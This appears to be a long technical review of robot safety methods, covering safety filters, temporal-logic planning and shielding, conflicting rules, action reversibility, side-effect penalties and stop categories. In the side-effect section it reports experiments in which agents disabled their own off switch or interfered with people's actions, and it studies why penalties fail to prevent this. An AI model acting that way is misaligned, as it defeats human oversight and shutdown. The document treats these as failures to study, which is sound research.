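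Suppose the heavy robot is 2.0 m from a person, travelling at 1.0 m/s, and checks every tenth of a second. If it held its speed for one more cycle and then braked, it would stop 0.6 m from the person, so the filter allows this. At 1.9 m, it would stop exactly 0.5 m away, which the filter still allows. At 1.8 m, it would stop 0.4 m away, so the filter rejects the command and the robot brakes immediately, stopping 0.5 m from the person.

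This requires one short simulation per cycle, which is feasible even for robots with many state variables. If the dynamics are uncertain, the filter has to simulate the set of all states the robot might reach, which takes longer. A poor fallback forces the filter to intervene early and often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type by the states in which each leaves the requested command unchanged.

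A more flexible kind of filter optimises a short plan at each cycle. It keeps the plan's first command as close as possible to the requested one, while requiring the plan to avoid failures and end in a known safe set. Tube-based versions allow for disturbances by surrounding the plan with a margin that contains every possible deviation. Hsu and colleagues note that the optimisation can need a lot of computation for robots with many variables or complicated limits. If the solver finds no plan, the robot can continue with the last valid one. Avoiding failure does not guarantee that the motion settles down. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds stability conditions and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance task.

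### What the guarantee assumes

Critics sometimes object that such methods promise absolute safety. Hsu and colleagues call this a misreading, because a guarantee only states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified kind of failure. For the filters here there are four main conditions:

- The model of the robot's motion is correct, or its errors stay within known bounds.
- The sensors report the true state, or err on the cautious side.
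- The motors and brakes can deliver the force that the filter calls for.
- At least one command satisfies all the limits at once.

Small model errors reduce the margin gradually. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. In the laboratory's first version, if the robot's actual speed can exceed the commanded speed by 0.1 m/s, the gap can shrink to 0.4 m. A robust filter subtracts the worst-case error in advance, which lowers the speed cap at 1.5 m from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s and preserves the full gap. The designer must still choose the error bound, and a very cautious one produces the "freezing robot" that hardly moves in a crowd.

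Sensor errors cause errors in *h*. If a scanner overestimates distances by 0.2 m, the 0.5 m gap is really 0.3 m, and a person the scanner misses is left out of the calculation. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on perception that never underestimates the space obstacles occupy. For hidden areas, Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that lets the robot move only if it can stop within the floor it has already confirmed to be clear. They prove that this works where nothing else moves, but a laboratory with people in it needs additional safeguards.

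Braking force can also fall short. If a puddle of solvent halves the heavy robot's deceleration, the robot needs about 1.74 m to stop from 0.86 m/s. The corrected barrier function permits that speed at 1.5 m from the person, so the robot hits them.

### Two limits and no permitted command

Suppose the robot is in a corridor too narrow to turn in. Ahead, 0.8 m away, someone is walking towards it at 0.8 m/s. Behind it, 0.7 m away, someone else is standing still. To keep the example simple, let the robot be a light one that can change speed instantly, and count forward speed *v* as positive. The barrier conditions are then

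- for the person ahead, *v* ≤ −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to reverse at 0.5 m/s or more
- for the person behind, *v* ≥ −0.2 m/s, so it may reverse at 0.2 m/s at most

The robot could satisfy either condition alone, but no speed satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives a general test for such conflicts. Each condition is written as an expression that must be at least zero, here −*v* − 0.5 and *v* + 0.2. The conditions are incompatible if the expressions can be added, with positive weights, so that the command cancels and a negative number remains. In the corridor, the two expressions add up to −0.3.

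Cohen and colleagues also prove that conflicts cannot arise when each limit is an upper or lower bound on a quantity that the robot can steer independently of the others. Their proof does not account for limits on the motors. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that with such limits, the program may be solvable in only part of the state space. Even one safety limit can create a conflict. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a limit on the state and a limit on the command may each be satisfiable alone but not together.

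A common response is to add slack, a variable that lets the robot miss a condition at a penalty. Ames and colleagues add slack only to performance conditions, so their car gives up its cruising speed before its following distance. This puts safety ahead of performance, and it is harmless as long as the safety conditions can all be met at once. Adding slack to the safety conditions also makes the program solvable, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the resulting command may be unsafe. With heavy, equal penalties in the corridor, the robot would reverse at about 0.35 m/s and violate both conditions by 0.15 m/s.

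Ranking the safety limits avoids such a compromise, but someone has to choose the ranking, and neither person in the corridor obviously deserves priority. The laboratory might reasonably prefer that the robot stand still, since the person walking can see it and stop. The optimisation will not produce that behaviour unless someone has specified it in advance.

Robust margins make this problem worse, because allowing for a speed error of 0.1 m/s in each condition widens the conflict from 0.3 to 0.5 m/s. A better approach is to compute one safe set for both limits together, so that the robot stays out of the corridor when people might close in from both ends. On a grid, this soon takes too much computation. In a furnished room, the robot's position, heading and speed require four variables and each person's position adds two, so two people bring the total to eight.

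## Theory: planning under rules, including rules that conflict

A safety filter corrects a robot's motion over the next few seconds. That is too late to enforce a rule such as "ask first, discard afterwards", whose two steps may be ten minutes apart, or to help when the planned route for an errand goes through a forbidden room. A planner can handle such rules earlier by excluding every plan that breaks them, provided someone has written the rules in a form a computer can search with.

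### Rules as formulas

A common choice is linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. Its formulas start from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the storeroom". They combine these with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "if ... then" (→) and operators for time. G φ means that φ is always true, and F φ means that φ is true eventually. φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some step and that φ holds at every step before it. The laboratory could write three of its requirements as

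- G(near → slow): whenever a person is near, the robot is slow
- F delivered: the robot eventually delivers the bottle
- (¬storeroom U approved) ∨ G ¬storeroom: the robot stays out of the storeroom until someone approves, or stays out for good

The second half of the storeroom formula is easy to forget. Without it, the formula would require an approval to come eventually, so a robot that never went near the storeroom would break the rule if nobody approved anything. RoboGuard, which a later section describes, checks language models' plans against formulas in temporal logic.

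### From a formula to a plan

Software can translate any such formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads which statements are true at each step. The storeroom formula yields the same two-state machine as the monitor for the storeroom door, with the states here labeled "unapproved" and "approved". A monitor uses the machine to refuse a forbidden step when it comes up, while a planner uses it to search for a route without forbidden steps.

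Suppose the laboratory's map has a corridor with one door to the supervisor's office and another to the storeroom. For simplicity, suppose also that the supervisor always approves when the robot visits the office. The planner pairs each of the three locations with each of the two automaton states, giving six combinations. It connects two combinations only if the map has a door between their locations and the automaton has a matching transition.

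The robot starts at (corridor, unapproved) and has to fetch a bottle from the storeroom. On the map, that takes one move. In the combined graph, that move is missing, and the shortest route is

(corridor, unapproved) → (office, approved) → (corridor, approved) → (storeroom, approved)

The robot passes through the corridor twice. The graph contains a move into the storeroom only on the second visit, when the combined state records the approval. Every route in the graph obeys the rule, so an ordinary shortest-path search can return only compliant plans.

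Some robot tasks, such as patrols, have no end. For these, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) uses Büchi automata, which accept an endless run if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. The planner looks for a route to a marked state and a loop that returns to it. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although single rules are usually short.

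### Formulas over measurements

Signal temporal logic replaces the true-or-false statements with measured quantities and adds time limits, so it can express "always keep at least 0.5 m away" or "stop within two seconds". It also gives each run a score called robustness. For the distance rule, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.5 m. A run whose smallest distance is 0.8 m scores +0.3, and one whose smallest distance is 0.4 m scores −0.1. A planner can use the score to prefer plans with a larger safety margin.

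Somebody still has to choose the thresholds. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. The recordings contain only acceptable driving, so the researchers create bad examples by distorting copies, for example by speeding them up or moving the robot closer to people. A language model then proposes formulas, and a search keeps those that best separate the originals from the distorted copies. This produces 17 conditions that must always hold, including a clearance of at least 0.48 m and a time to collision with a pedestrian of at least 0.42 seconds.

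Nukapotula and colleagues used this formula to veto the actions of two simulated navigation agents that had trained without it. The share of runs ending in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one agent and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other, and neither agent's success rate changed by more than about one percentage point. Their runs on a physical wheeled robot provide little evidence about the formula, because a plain distance monitor triggered the replanning in those runs.

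### Shields for learning agents

The storeroom example assumed that a visit to the office always produces an approval. A robot's surroundings can usually respond in several ways, and an agent that learns by trial and error will also try bad actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, deal with both problems by computing a shield before training starts. They set up a game in which the agent chooses an action and the surroundings can respond in any way that a model allows. The shield removes an action if the responses that follow could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next. It leaves all other actions available.

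Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. While the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in each second, and between zero and one litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Opening it could therefore add six litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield removes "open" from the controller's options whenever the level is above 93 litres. A check of only the current level would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, because the tank is not yet close to overflowing.

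Engineers can put the shield before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the agent also works with an already trained control policy. But the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces, so the shield has to stay in place when the robot is deployed.

The model can be coarse. The tank's shield needs the range of possible flows but not the heating costs that the agent is learning to reduce. But the model must include everything that can happen. If a faulty valve let in three litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any observation that the model excludes as a win for the shield, and in their tank example the shield allows every action from then on. A builder who wants protection in that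 situation has to add it separately, such as an automatic stop.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields without knowing the model in advance. They estimate from samples how likely each outcome of an action is, keep a range around each estimate, and build the shield for the worst values in those ranges. With high confidence, the probability of violating the formula then stays below a chosen limit. In their experiments, that probability could exceed the limit when shields were built from single best estimates. Their own shields became less restrictive as more samples narrowed the ranges.

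### Average budgets and rare disasters

Another approach gives the agent a budget for harm. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities and earns a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a budget *d* for the whole run:

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward and *c*ₜ the cost at step *t*, and E is the expected value, or the average over many runs.

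Suppose the laboratory counts spilled solvent as the cost and allows an average of 10 ml per errand. A slow control policy spills 8 ml on every errand. A fast one spills nothing on 995 errands out of 1,000 and drops a full one-litre bottle on the other five, an average of 5 ml per errand. Both policies meet the limit, and the optimisation selects the fast one because it earns more reward by finishing sooner. At 20 errands a day, the robot then spills a litre of solvent on the floor about every ten working days.

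Limits on something other than the average can exclude the fast control policy:

| Limit | Slow control policy | Fast control policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average spill of at most 10 ml | Met: 8 ml | Met: 5 ml |
| Chance constraint: at most 1 errand in 1,000 spills over 100 ml | Met: none | Broken: 5 in 1,000 |
| Tail-risk constraint: the worst 1% of errands average at most 50 ml | Met: 8 ml | Broken: 500 ml |
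| Worst-case constraint: no errand spills over 100 ml | Met | Broken |

A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds a threshold, but not by how much, so a broken bottle counts the same as a fire if both exceed it. A tail-risk constraint accounts for severity, but it requires an estimate of how bad the rarest outcomes are. A worst-case constraint is the strictest, but it covers only the failures that have been listed. If the list includes a slip from any grip, the robot can meet the constraint only by carrying no glass.

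Rare harms also take many trials to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one errand in 1,000 ends in a large spill, the laboratory would need to run about 3,000 errands in a row without a large spill.

A common training method penalizes whatever the rule limits and adjusts the penalty until the limit is met. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say this often works well in practice but, unlike a shield, cannot guarantee safety at every moment. Their shield directly enforces a chance constraint, which is a limit on the probability of a violation. It allows only choices whose worst-case expected risk fits within what remains of that limit.

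### When the rules cannot all hold

A planner can find that no plan meets every rule, just as the robot between two people in the corridor had no speed that met both limits. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from the road. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put its passengers' comfort ahead of staying on the correct side.

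Minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks the least important rules. Tůmová and colleagues give the formula for each rule a reward and search for the plan with the highest total. If the rewards for three rules are 4, 2 and 1, a plan that keeps only the top rule scores 4, while a plan that keeps only the other two scores 3. Doubling the reward at each rank ensures that lower-ranked rules together can never outweigh a higher-ranked one. Trying every subset of *n* rules could take 2ⁿ searches, so Tůmová and colleagues build the rewards into a single automaton and search once. The scoring is all or nothing, so a car that touches the lane line for a moment loses as much as one that drives the whole way on the wrong side.

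Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, measure how badly a plan breaks each rule. They developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. The score for a speed limit might be the time spent above it, and the score for hitting a person might be the energy transferred to the body. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule can rank above another, or the two can be equal or not comparable. No plan is forbidden outright, because the car still has to do something when every available plan breaks a rule.

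One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. A car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. A 1 means the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

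Suppose the top rule is "do not get blocked" and the bottom one is "keep the path short". The top rule eliminates path a. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, b beats c and d, and the car stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, b loses to both c and d. Those two tie on every rule except length, so the car takes c, the shorter of the two, and crosses the line. If nobody ranks the two middle rules against each other, the rulebook still ranks c above d and every other path above a, but the developer has to choose between b and c.

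The ranking can also settle moral questions. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car cannot stop and must either hit the object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane, even if swerving would do less damage. They think national regulations should ideally set such priorities after public discussion.

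Under a strict ranking of rules, a tiny difference on a higher rule can outweigh a large difference on a lower one. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, compare a plan with violation scores of 3.005 and 100 on two rules with another that scores 3.006 and 2. The first plan wins because its score on the top rule is 0.001 lower, even though it does far worse on the other rule. They therefore sort the scores into bands before comparing them, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can count as the same. The drawback is that the planner ignores real differences within a band, even on the most important rule.

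In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The best path has banded scores of 0, 1 and 1, because it overtakes and then returns to its lane. A path that never leaves the lane scores 0, 5 and 0, so it loses on progress. Without a higher rule against it, the same ranking would also send the car past a stopped school bus. Driverless cars have passed such buses, as a later section describes. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve every deliberate violation, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is not given.

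Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and tested a ranking of them against human judgement. Because the rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, the researchers ranked them in groups. The ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of simulated drives 80.9% of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement may be among people themselves. Some of the ranking's disagreement with people was systematic, however. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the ranking favoured an evasive lane change, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

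### Training a planner to comply

Developers can also train a language model to produce compliant plans. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for four simple planning domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects with two grippers, and tightening nuts. It uses rules written in PDDL3, a planning language that can express constraints such as "never put a block on a fragile one". The model first learns to imitate plans that a validator has approved. It then generates its own plans, which the validator scores. A plan that breaks a safety constraint always scores lower than one that follows the constraints but fails to reach the goal.

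Before training, the larger of the two models that the researchers trained on all four domains solved almost none of the problems. Afterwards it solved 95.5% of 200 test problems and broke a safety constraint in one. When the researchers described the same problems in ordinary English, its success rate fell to 84% and it broke constraints in eight. The test problems were new but came from the four training domains, so the results don't show whether the model would respect rules in a domain it had never seen.

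Fan and colleagues also combined the trained model with an outside verifier that returns faulty plans for another attempt. Success rose to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model reached only 25% with the same verifier. Training therefore helps avoid wasted attempts. A laboratory that handles acid should still keep the verifier, because one violation in 200 plans is the same rate at which the fast control policy broke bottles.

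### When the formula misses the point

All these methods make a plan comply with a formula, but the formula may differ from what its author meant. The rule G(near → slow) holds on every run in which the detector misses the person, because "near" is then never true. The mistake can also be in the arithmetic. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which trains traffic rules into a driving model, turns the UK Highway Code's advice on following distance into a base distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If the factor is 1.5 for fog and 2 for a wet road, the formula doubles the distance on a wet road whether or not there is fog.

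Small changes in a rule's wording can change decisions. Chang and colleagues rewrote their rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it applied to the centre of the car instead of the whole car. The ranking then reversed or changed in 69 comparisons, and its agreement with people fell from about 81% to 79%. Reading the formula more carefully may not reveal such problems, since user studies cited by Halder and colleagues cast doubt on how well people can interpret signal temporal logic.

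Testing a formula on recorded behaviour is more informative. Nukapotula and colleagues ran theirs on 1,696 moments when a simulator had registered contact with a person. It flagged only 52% of them, so a robot could satisfy the formula on every run and still bump into people. It also raised a false alarm in 22% of the periods without contact.

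## Theory: actions that cannot be undone

A check that misses some violations may be good enough if someone can fix the result afterwards. A bottle on the wrong shelf takes a minute to move. If the robot is about to drop the bottle, the check has to catch the violation before it happens. Planning researchers have defined the difference between these two cases, and there are several degrees in between.

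### Degrees of reversibility

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable in a state *s* if some sequence of available actions leads from the resulting state back to *s*. Undoing one action can take several. In one of the paper's examples, a satellite switches off an instrument. Switching it on again wipes the calibration, so the satellite also has to turn to a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back.

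Returning to exactly the same state is often unnecessary. Daum and colleagues call an action "rectifiable" if everything that was true before can be made true again, whatever else has become true. A robot that returns a bottle but leaves the storeroom light on meets this standard. However, the definition assumes that extra facts do no harm. Unless the model lists "the floor is dry" among the facts to restore, a puddle is treated as harmless.

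Most robot actions have more than one possible outcome. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call an action weakly reversible if, after every outcome, at least one possible course of events leads back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if some recovery plan guarantees that return. Their example is airing a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, which would make the action only weakly reversible. But if the window is safe to close once the door is shut, the action is strongly reversible, because the plan can shut the door first.

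The strong guarantee ensures an eventual return, assuming that every possible outcome occurs if the robot tries often enough. A gripper that misses a vial one time in ten satisfies this assumption, but one with a torn finger may miss every time.

Software can test for these properties, but the tests scale badly. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete and deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. All known methods for deciding weak reversibility can take exponential time in the size of the model, and any method for deciding strong reversibility must take exponential time on some models. For general action templates such as "pick up any object", Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) find that no algorithm can settle some of the questions.

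Engineers will therefore often label actions by hand, as Qin and colleagues do in their capability packages. Such labels depend partly on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the 73 that differed were more cautious. Some of the disagreement was about whether an action is still reversible once an outsider has seen its effect.

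### Reversible at too high a price

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds costs to these definitions. An action is reversible within a budget *k* if undoing it costs at most *k*. The weak version applies this limit only to the cheapest successful way back from each outcome, while the strong version applies it to every path that the recovery plan could produce.

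Their example is a software agent that orders a product. If the order has shipped, undoing it means returning the item (cost 10), searching for it again (cost 1) and putting it back in the basket (cost 1), so the weak cost is 12. But the product may sell out just before the agent puts it in the basket, and then the agent has to search again. Nothing limits how often this can happen, so the strong cost has no upper bound, even though the agent eventually succeeds.

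Canonaco and colleagues do not calculate an expected cost because their models contain no probabilities. If each attempt to fill the basket succeeded nine times in ten, the average cost of undoing a shipped order would be 10 + 2/0.9, or about 12.2. The average cost can therefore be modest even when the worst case is unbounded. An unbounded worst case is still a useful warning when nobody knows the probabilities, which is common when a robot does something new.

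An ordinary movement by the laboratory's robot could have a large recovery cost. Suppose the robot tips 40 unlabelled vials out of their numbered slots into one tray. Putting the vials back is easy, but finding out which slot each one came from means analysing them at 30 each, or about 1,200 in total. If the laboratory accepts recovery costs of up to 50, it should treat the tipping as irreversible. Labelling the vials first would reduce the recovery to a few minutes of sorting.

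Some actions destroy the information needed for recovery. If a robot wipes a whiteboard without recording what was on it, the board ends up blank whatever was written there, so no recovery plan can determine what to restore. Canonaco and colleagues test for this before they search for a recovery plan, by checking whether an action changes anything whose earlier value its preconditions don't specify.

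They applied their full set of tests to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. For 900 actions, they found a possible way back from every outcome, but only 383 of these had a guaranteed upper limit on the cost of returning. Another 158 were irreversible, and the tests could not classify the remaining 813. Little can be inferred about robots from these proportions, since 504 of the 506 actions with a guaranteed return but no cost limit came from a single problem about air travel. Their practical proposal still applies to robots, which is that an agent should consider asking a person before taking an action with no acceptable limit on its recovery cost.

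### Three meanings of rollback

Engineers use "rollback" for restoring an agent's memory, for returning a robot to a safe pose, and for restoring the world. After the laboratory's robot has dropped a bottle of solvent, these come apart:

| What the system restores | Possible after the bottle breaks? | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's memory | Yes, by deleting recent entries or loading a saved copy | Glass and solvent, which the agent may no longer have on record |
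| The robot's pose | Usually, if the path is clear and the arm still works | Glass and solvent, which the wheels may spread |
| The world | No | People can clean the floor and buy another bottle |

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, make a similar division for software agents. A system can always cut back an agent's record of what it has learned, but it can only partly roll back the agent's changes to the outside world. They also separate reversible actions, which have an exact inverse, from "compensable" ones, where a further action makes the result acceptable, as when a booking is cancelled for a fee. If a robot drops a bottle of ordinary solvent, the action is compensable as long as nobody is hurt, but the same movement is irreversible if the robot drops the only sample from a finished experiment.

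Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A robot also needs the physical means to restore that state. The inventory may record exactly what was in the bottle, but no available action puts the solvent back.

Even a successful restoration can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi had a program restore a file after a second person had edited it. Replacing the whole file brought back the old text and deleted the second person's edits. A robot that put a bench back to last night's arrangement could likewise undo the work a chemist had done that morning.

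Irreversible failures also limit the value of retrying. Wang and colleagues calculate how much a robot gains from detecting and repeating failed steps. If a grasp succeeds 85% of the time and the robot always recognises failure, five attempts raise the success rate to 99.99%. Their formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, which assumes that failure leaves the bottle intact. If a third of failures break the bottle, each attempt has an 85% chance of success, a 10% chance of a harmless miss and a 5% chance of breakage, and about one errand in 18 ends with a broken bottle, however many attempts the robot may make. False reports of failure are also dangerous, because a robot that wrongly concludes it has not poured the acid will pour it again.

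A later section gives measured success rates for rollback on robots. The table is needed to interpret those rates, because a robot can return to its starting pose every time without repairing anything.

### Keeping a way back

A robot that learns by trial and error is likely to take irreversible actions before it can recognise them. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most learning methods assume the system can eventually recover from any mistake, whereas most physical systems would break first. They compare safe exploration to a novice keeping a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it is shut down.

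Their method lets the robot explore only if it could get home with at least a chosen probability δ:

Pr(reaches home | follows πₒ until time *T*, then πᵣ) ≥ δ

Here πₒ is the control policy for exploring, πᵣ is the control policy for returning, and *T* is the time when someone recalls the robot, which is unknown to the robot in advance. The probability accounts for both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how its surroundings work.

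That uncertainty makes two shortcuts unsafe. The first is to check only that a way home exists. Suppose a robot enters a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a shaft, and cannot tell which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it. The formula therefore requires a single return policy that works across all the possibilities. The second shortcut is to plan with average probabilities. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal chances. On average it opens on half of all attempts, so a planner using the average would calculate that the robot can get out by trying repeatedly, when in half the cases it would stay trapped.

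Finding out whether any control policy satisfies the constraint is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The robot remains safe at level δ but may explore less than it could. A later paper, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), uses a simulated Mars rover to show why a robot needs both safe states and a way back. When the rover checked only whether each state was safe, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. When it checked only for a way back, it treated the whole map as reachable, including the dangerous slopes. With both checks, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

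The main objection is that the constraint's effect depends on what "home" includes. If the model records only the robot's position, the robot can smash every bottle in the room and still get home, but if the model records the bottles too, the constraint can rule out useful work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot making an omelette. If the robot must always be able to restore the starting state, it can never break an egg, however large the reward for making the omelette.

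### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace the ban with a penalty. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times a measure *d* of how far it has disturbed the world. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase but not the value of an omelette. Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

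where *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the baseline state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and *S* is the set of all states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it cannot.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms and there are two bottles, each either whole or broken. At the start, the robot can reach all eight possible states. After it breaks one bottle, it can no longer reach four of them, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach six, and the penalty rises to 0.75. A penalty based only on whether the robot could still return to the original state would reach its maximum after the first bottle broke, so breaking the second would add nothing to it.

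The choice of baseline matters as much. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the agent instead compares the world with how it would be had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both problems.

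The main objection to relative reachability is that doing nothing may be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than crashing, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The calculation also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small simulated worlds. The method gives all states equal weight, although Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from people.

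Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach other states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and define

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal *i* after the given action. Breaking expensive equipment makes many possible goals harder to achieve, so it gets a large penalty even if nobody has listed it as forbidden. In small grid worlds, the agent avoided side effects with as few as five randomly generated goals.

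Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. This discourages it from disabling its own off switch, which would increase its ability to do almost anything. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for losses sometimes disabled the switch.

Attainable utility preservation can penalize an action too little when its effect is delayed. Suppose the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the off switch, and an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, while doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, even though the action prevents the shutdown entirely. The version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed this test. Simulating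 several steps ahead reveals the delayed effect, but a laboratory robot would need a model that predicts spills and breakages to do this.

Both penalties can also suppress useful changes. The online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* includes the objection that an agent minimising side effects will minimise the good ones too. In the extreme, the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues' agent never reached its goal once λ exceeded 1. In *RLVP* (2026), training with penalties but no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every run. A penalty also does not block actions when the robot is in use, so it can make harmful proposals rarer but cannot replace a check.

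### Stopping has effects too

The car on the winding road is a problem for monitors as well as for penalties, since many monitors fall back on stopping when something goes wrong. "Stop" can mean several things on a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power.
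- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under power and leaves the power on.

An arm bolted to a bench, with brakes that clamp when the power fails, can usually tolerate a category 0 stop. Its gripper may not, because a suction gripper drops the bottle when it loses power.

A balancing robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its lean. If its centre of mass is one metre up and it tips like a rigid pole, a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 30 degrees within roughly a second of losing power. A category 1 stop only postpones the fall unless the robot sits or kneels before losing power. A category 2 stop keeps it standing, but relies on the battery, sensors and balance software, any of which may be the reason for stopping. The section on law and standards covers how standards deal with such robots.

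Where a vehicle stops can matter more than how it stops. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and detects a fault 6 m before a railway crossing. It needs 10 m to stop, so braking leaves it 4 m into the crossing. If the crossing is 8 m deep and the car is 5 m long, the car can clear it by driving on for 19 m, which takes 1.9 seconds. Continuing is safer if the steering and motor still work and the road beyond is free. The car should therefore check for space on the far side while it can still stop before the crossing.

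The same reasoning applies to the minimal risk condition, the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The roadside is often a good choice, but pulling over is another movement with its own risks, as in the Cruise accident covered in a later section. A monitor needs a stopping procedure for each situation, and the robot has to avoid situations without one. The novice's helicopter has such a procedure near the ground but not at 50 metres.

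### When to ask a person first

If the robot cannot undo an action and has time to wait, it can ask. Suppose it is about to discard a sample worth 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that it has the wrong sample. The expected loss is 1% of 10,000, or 100. If interrupting a chemist costs 5, asking is well worth it. In general, asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *A*

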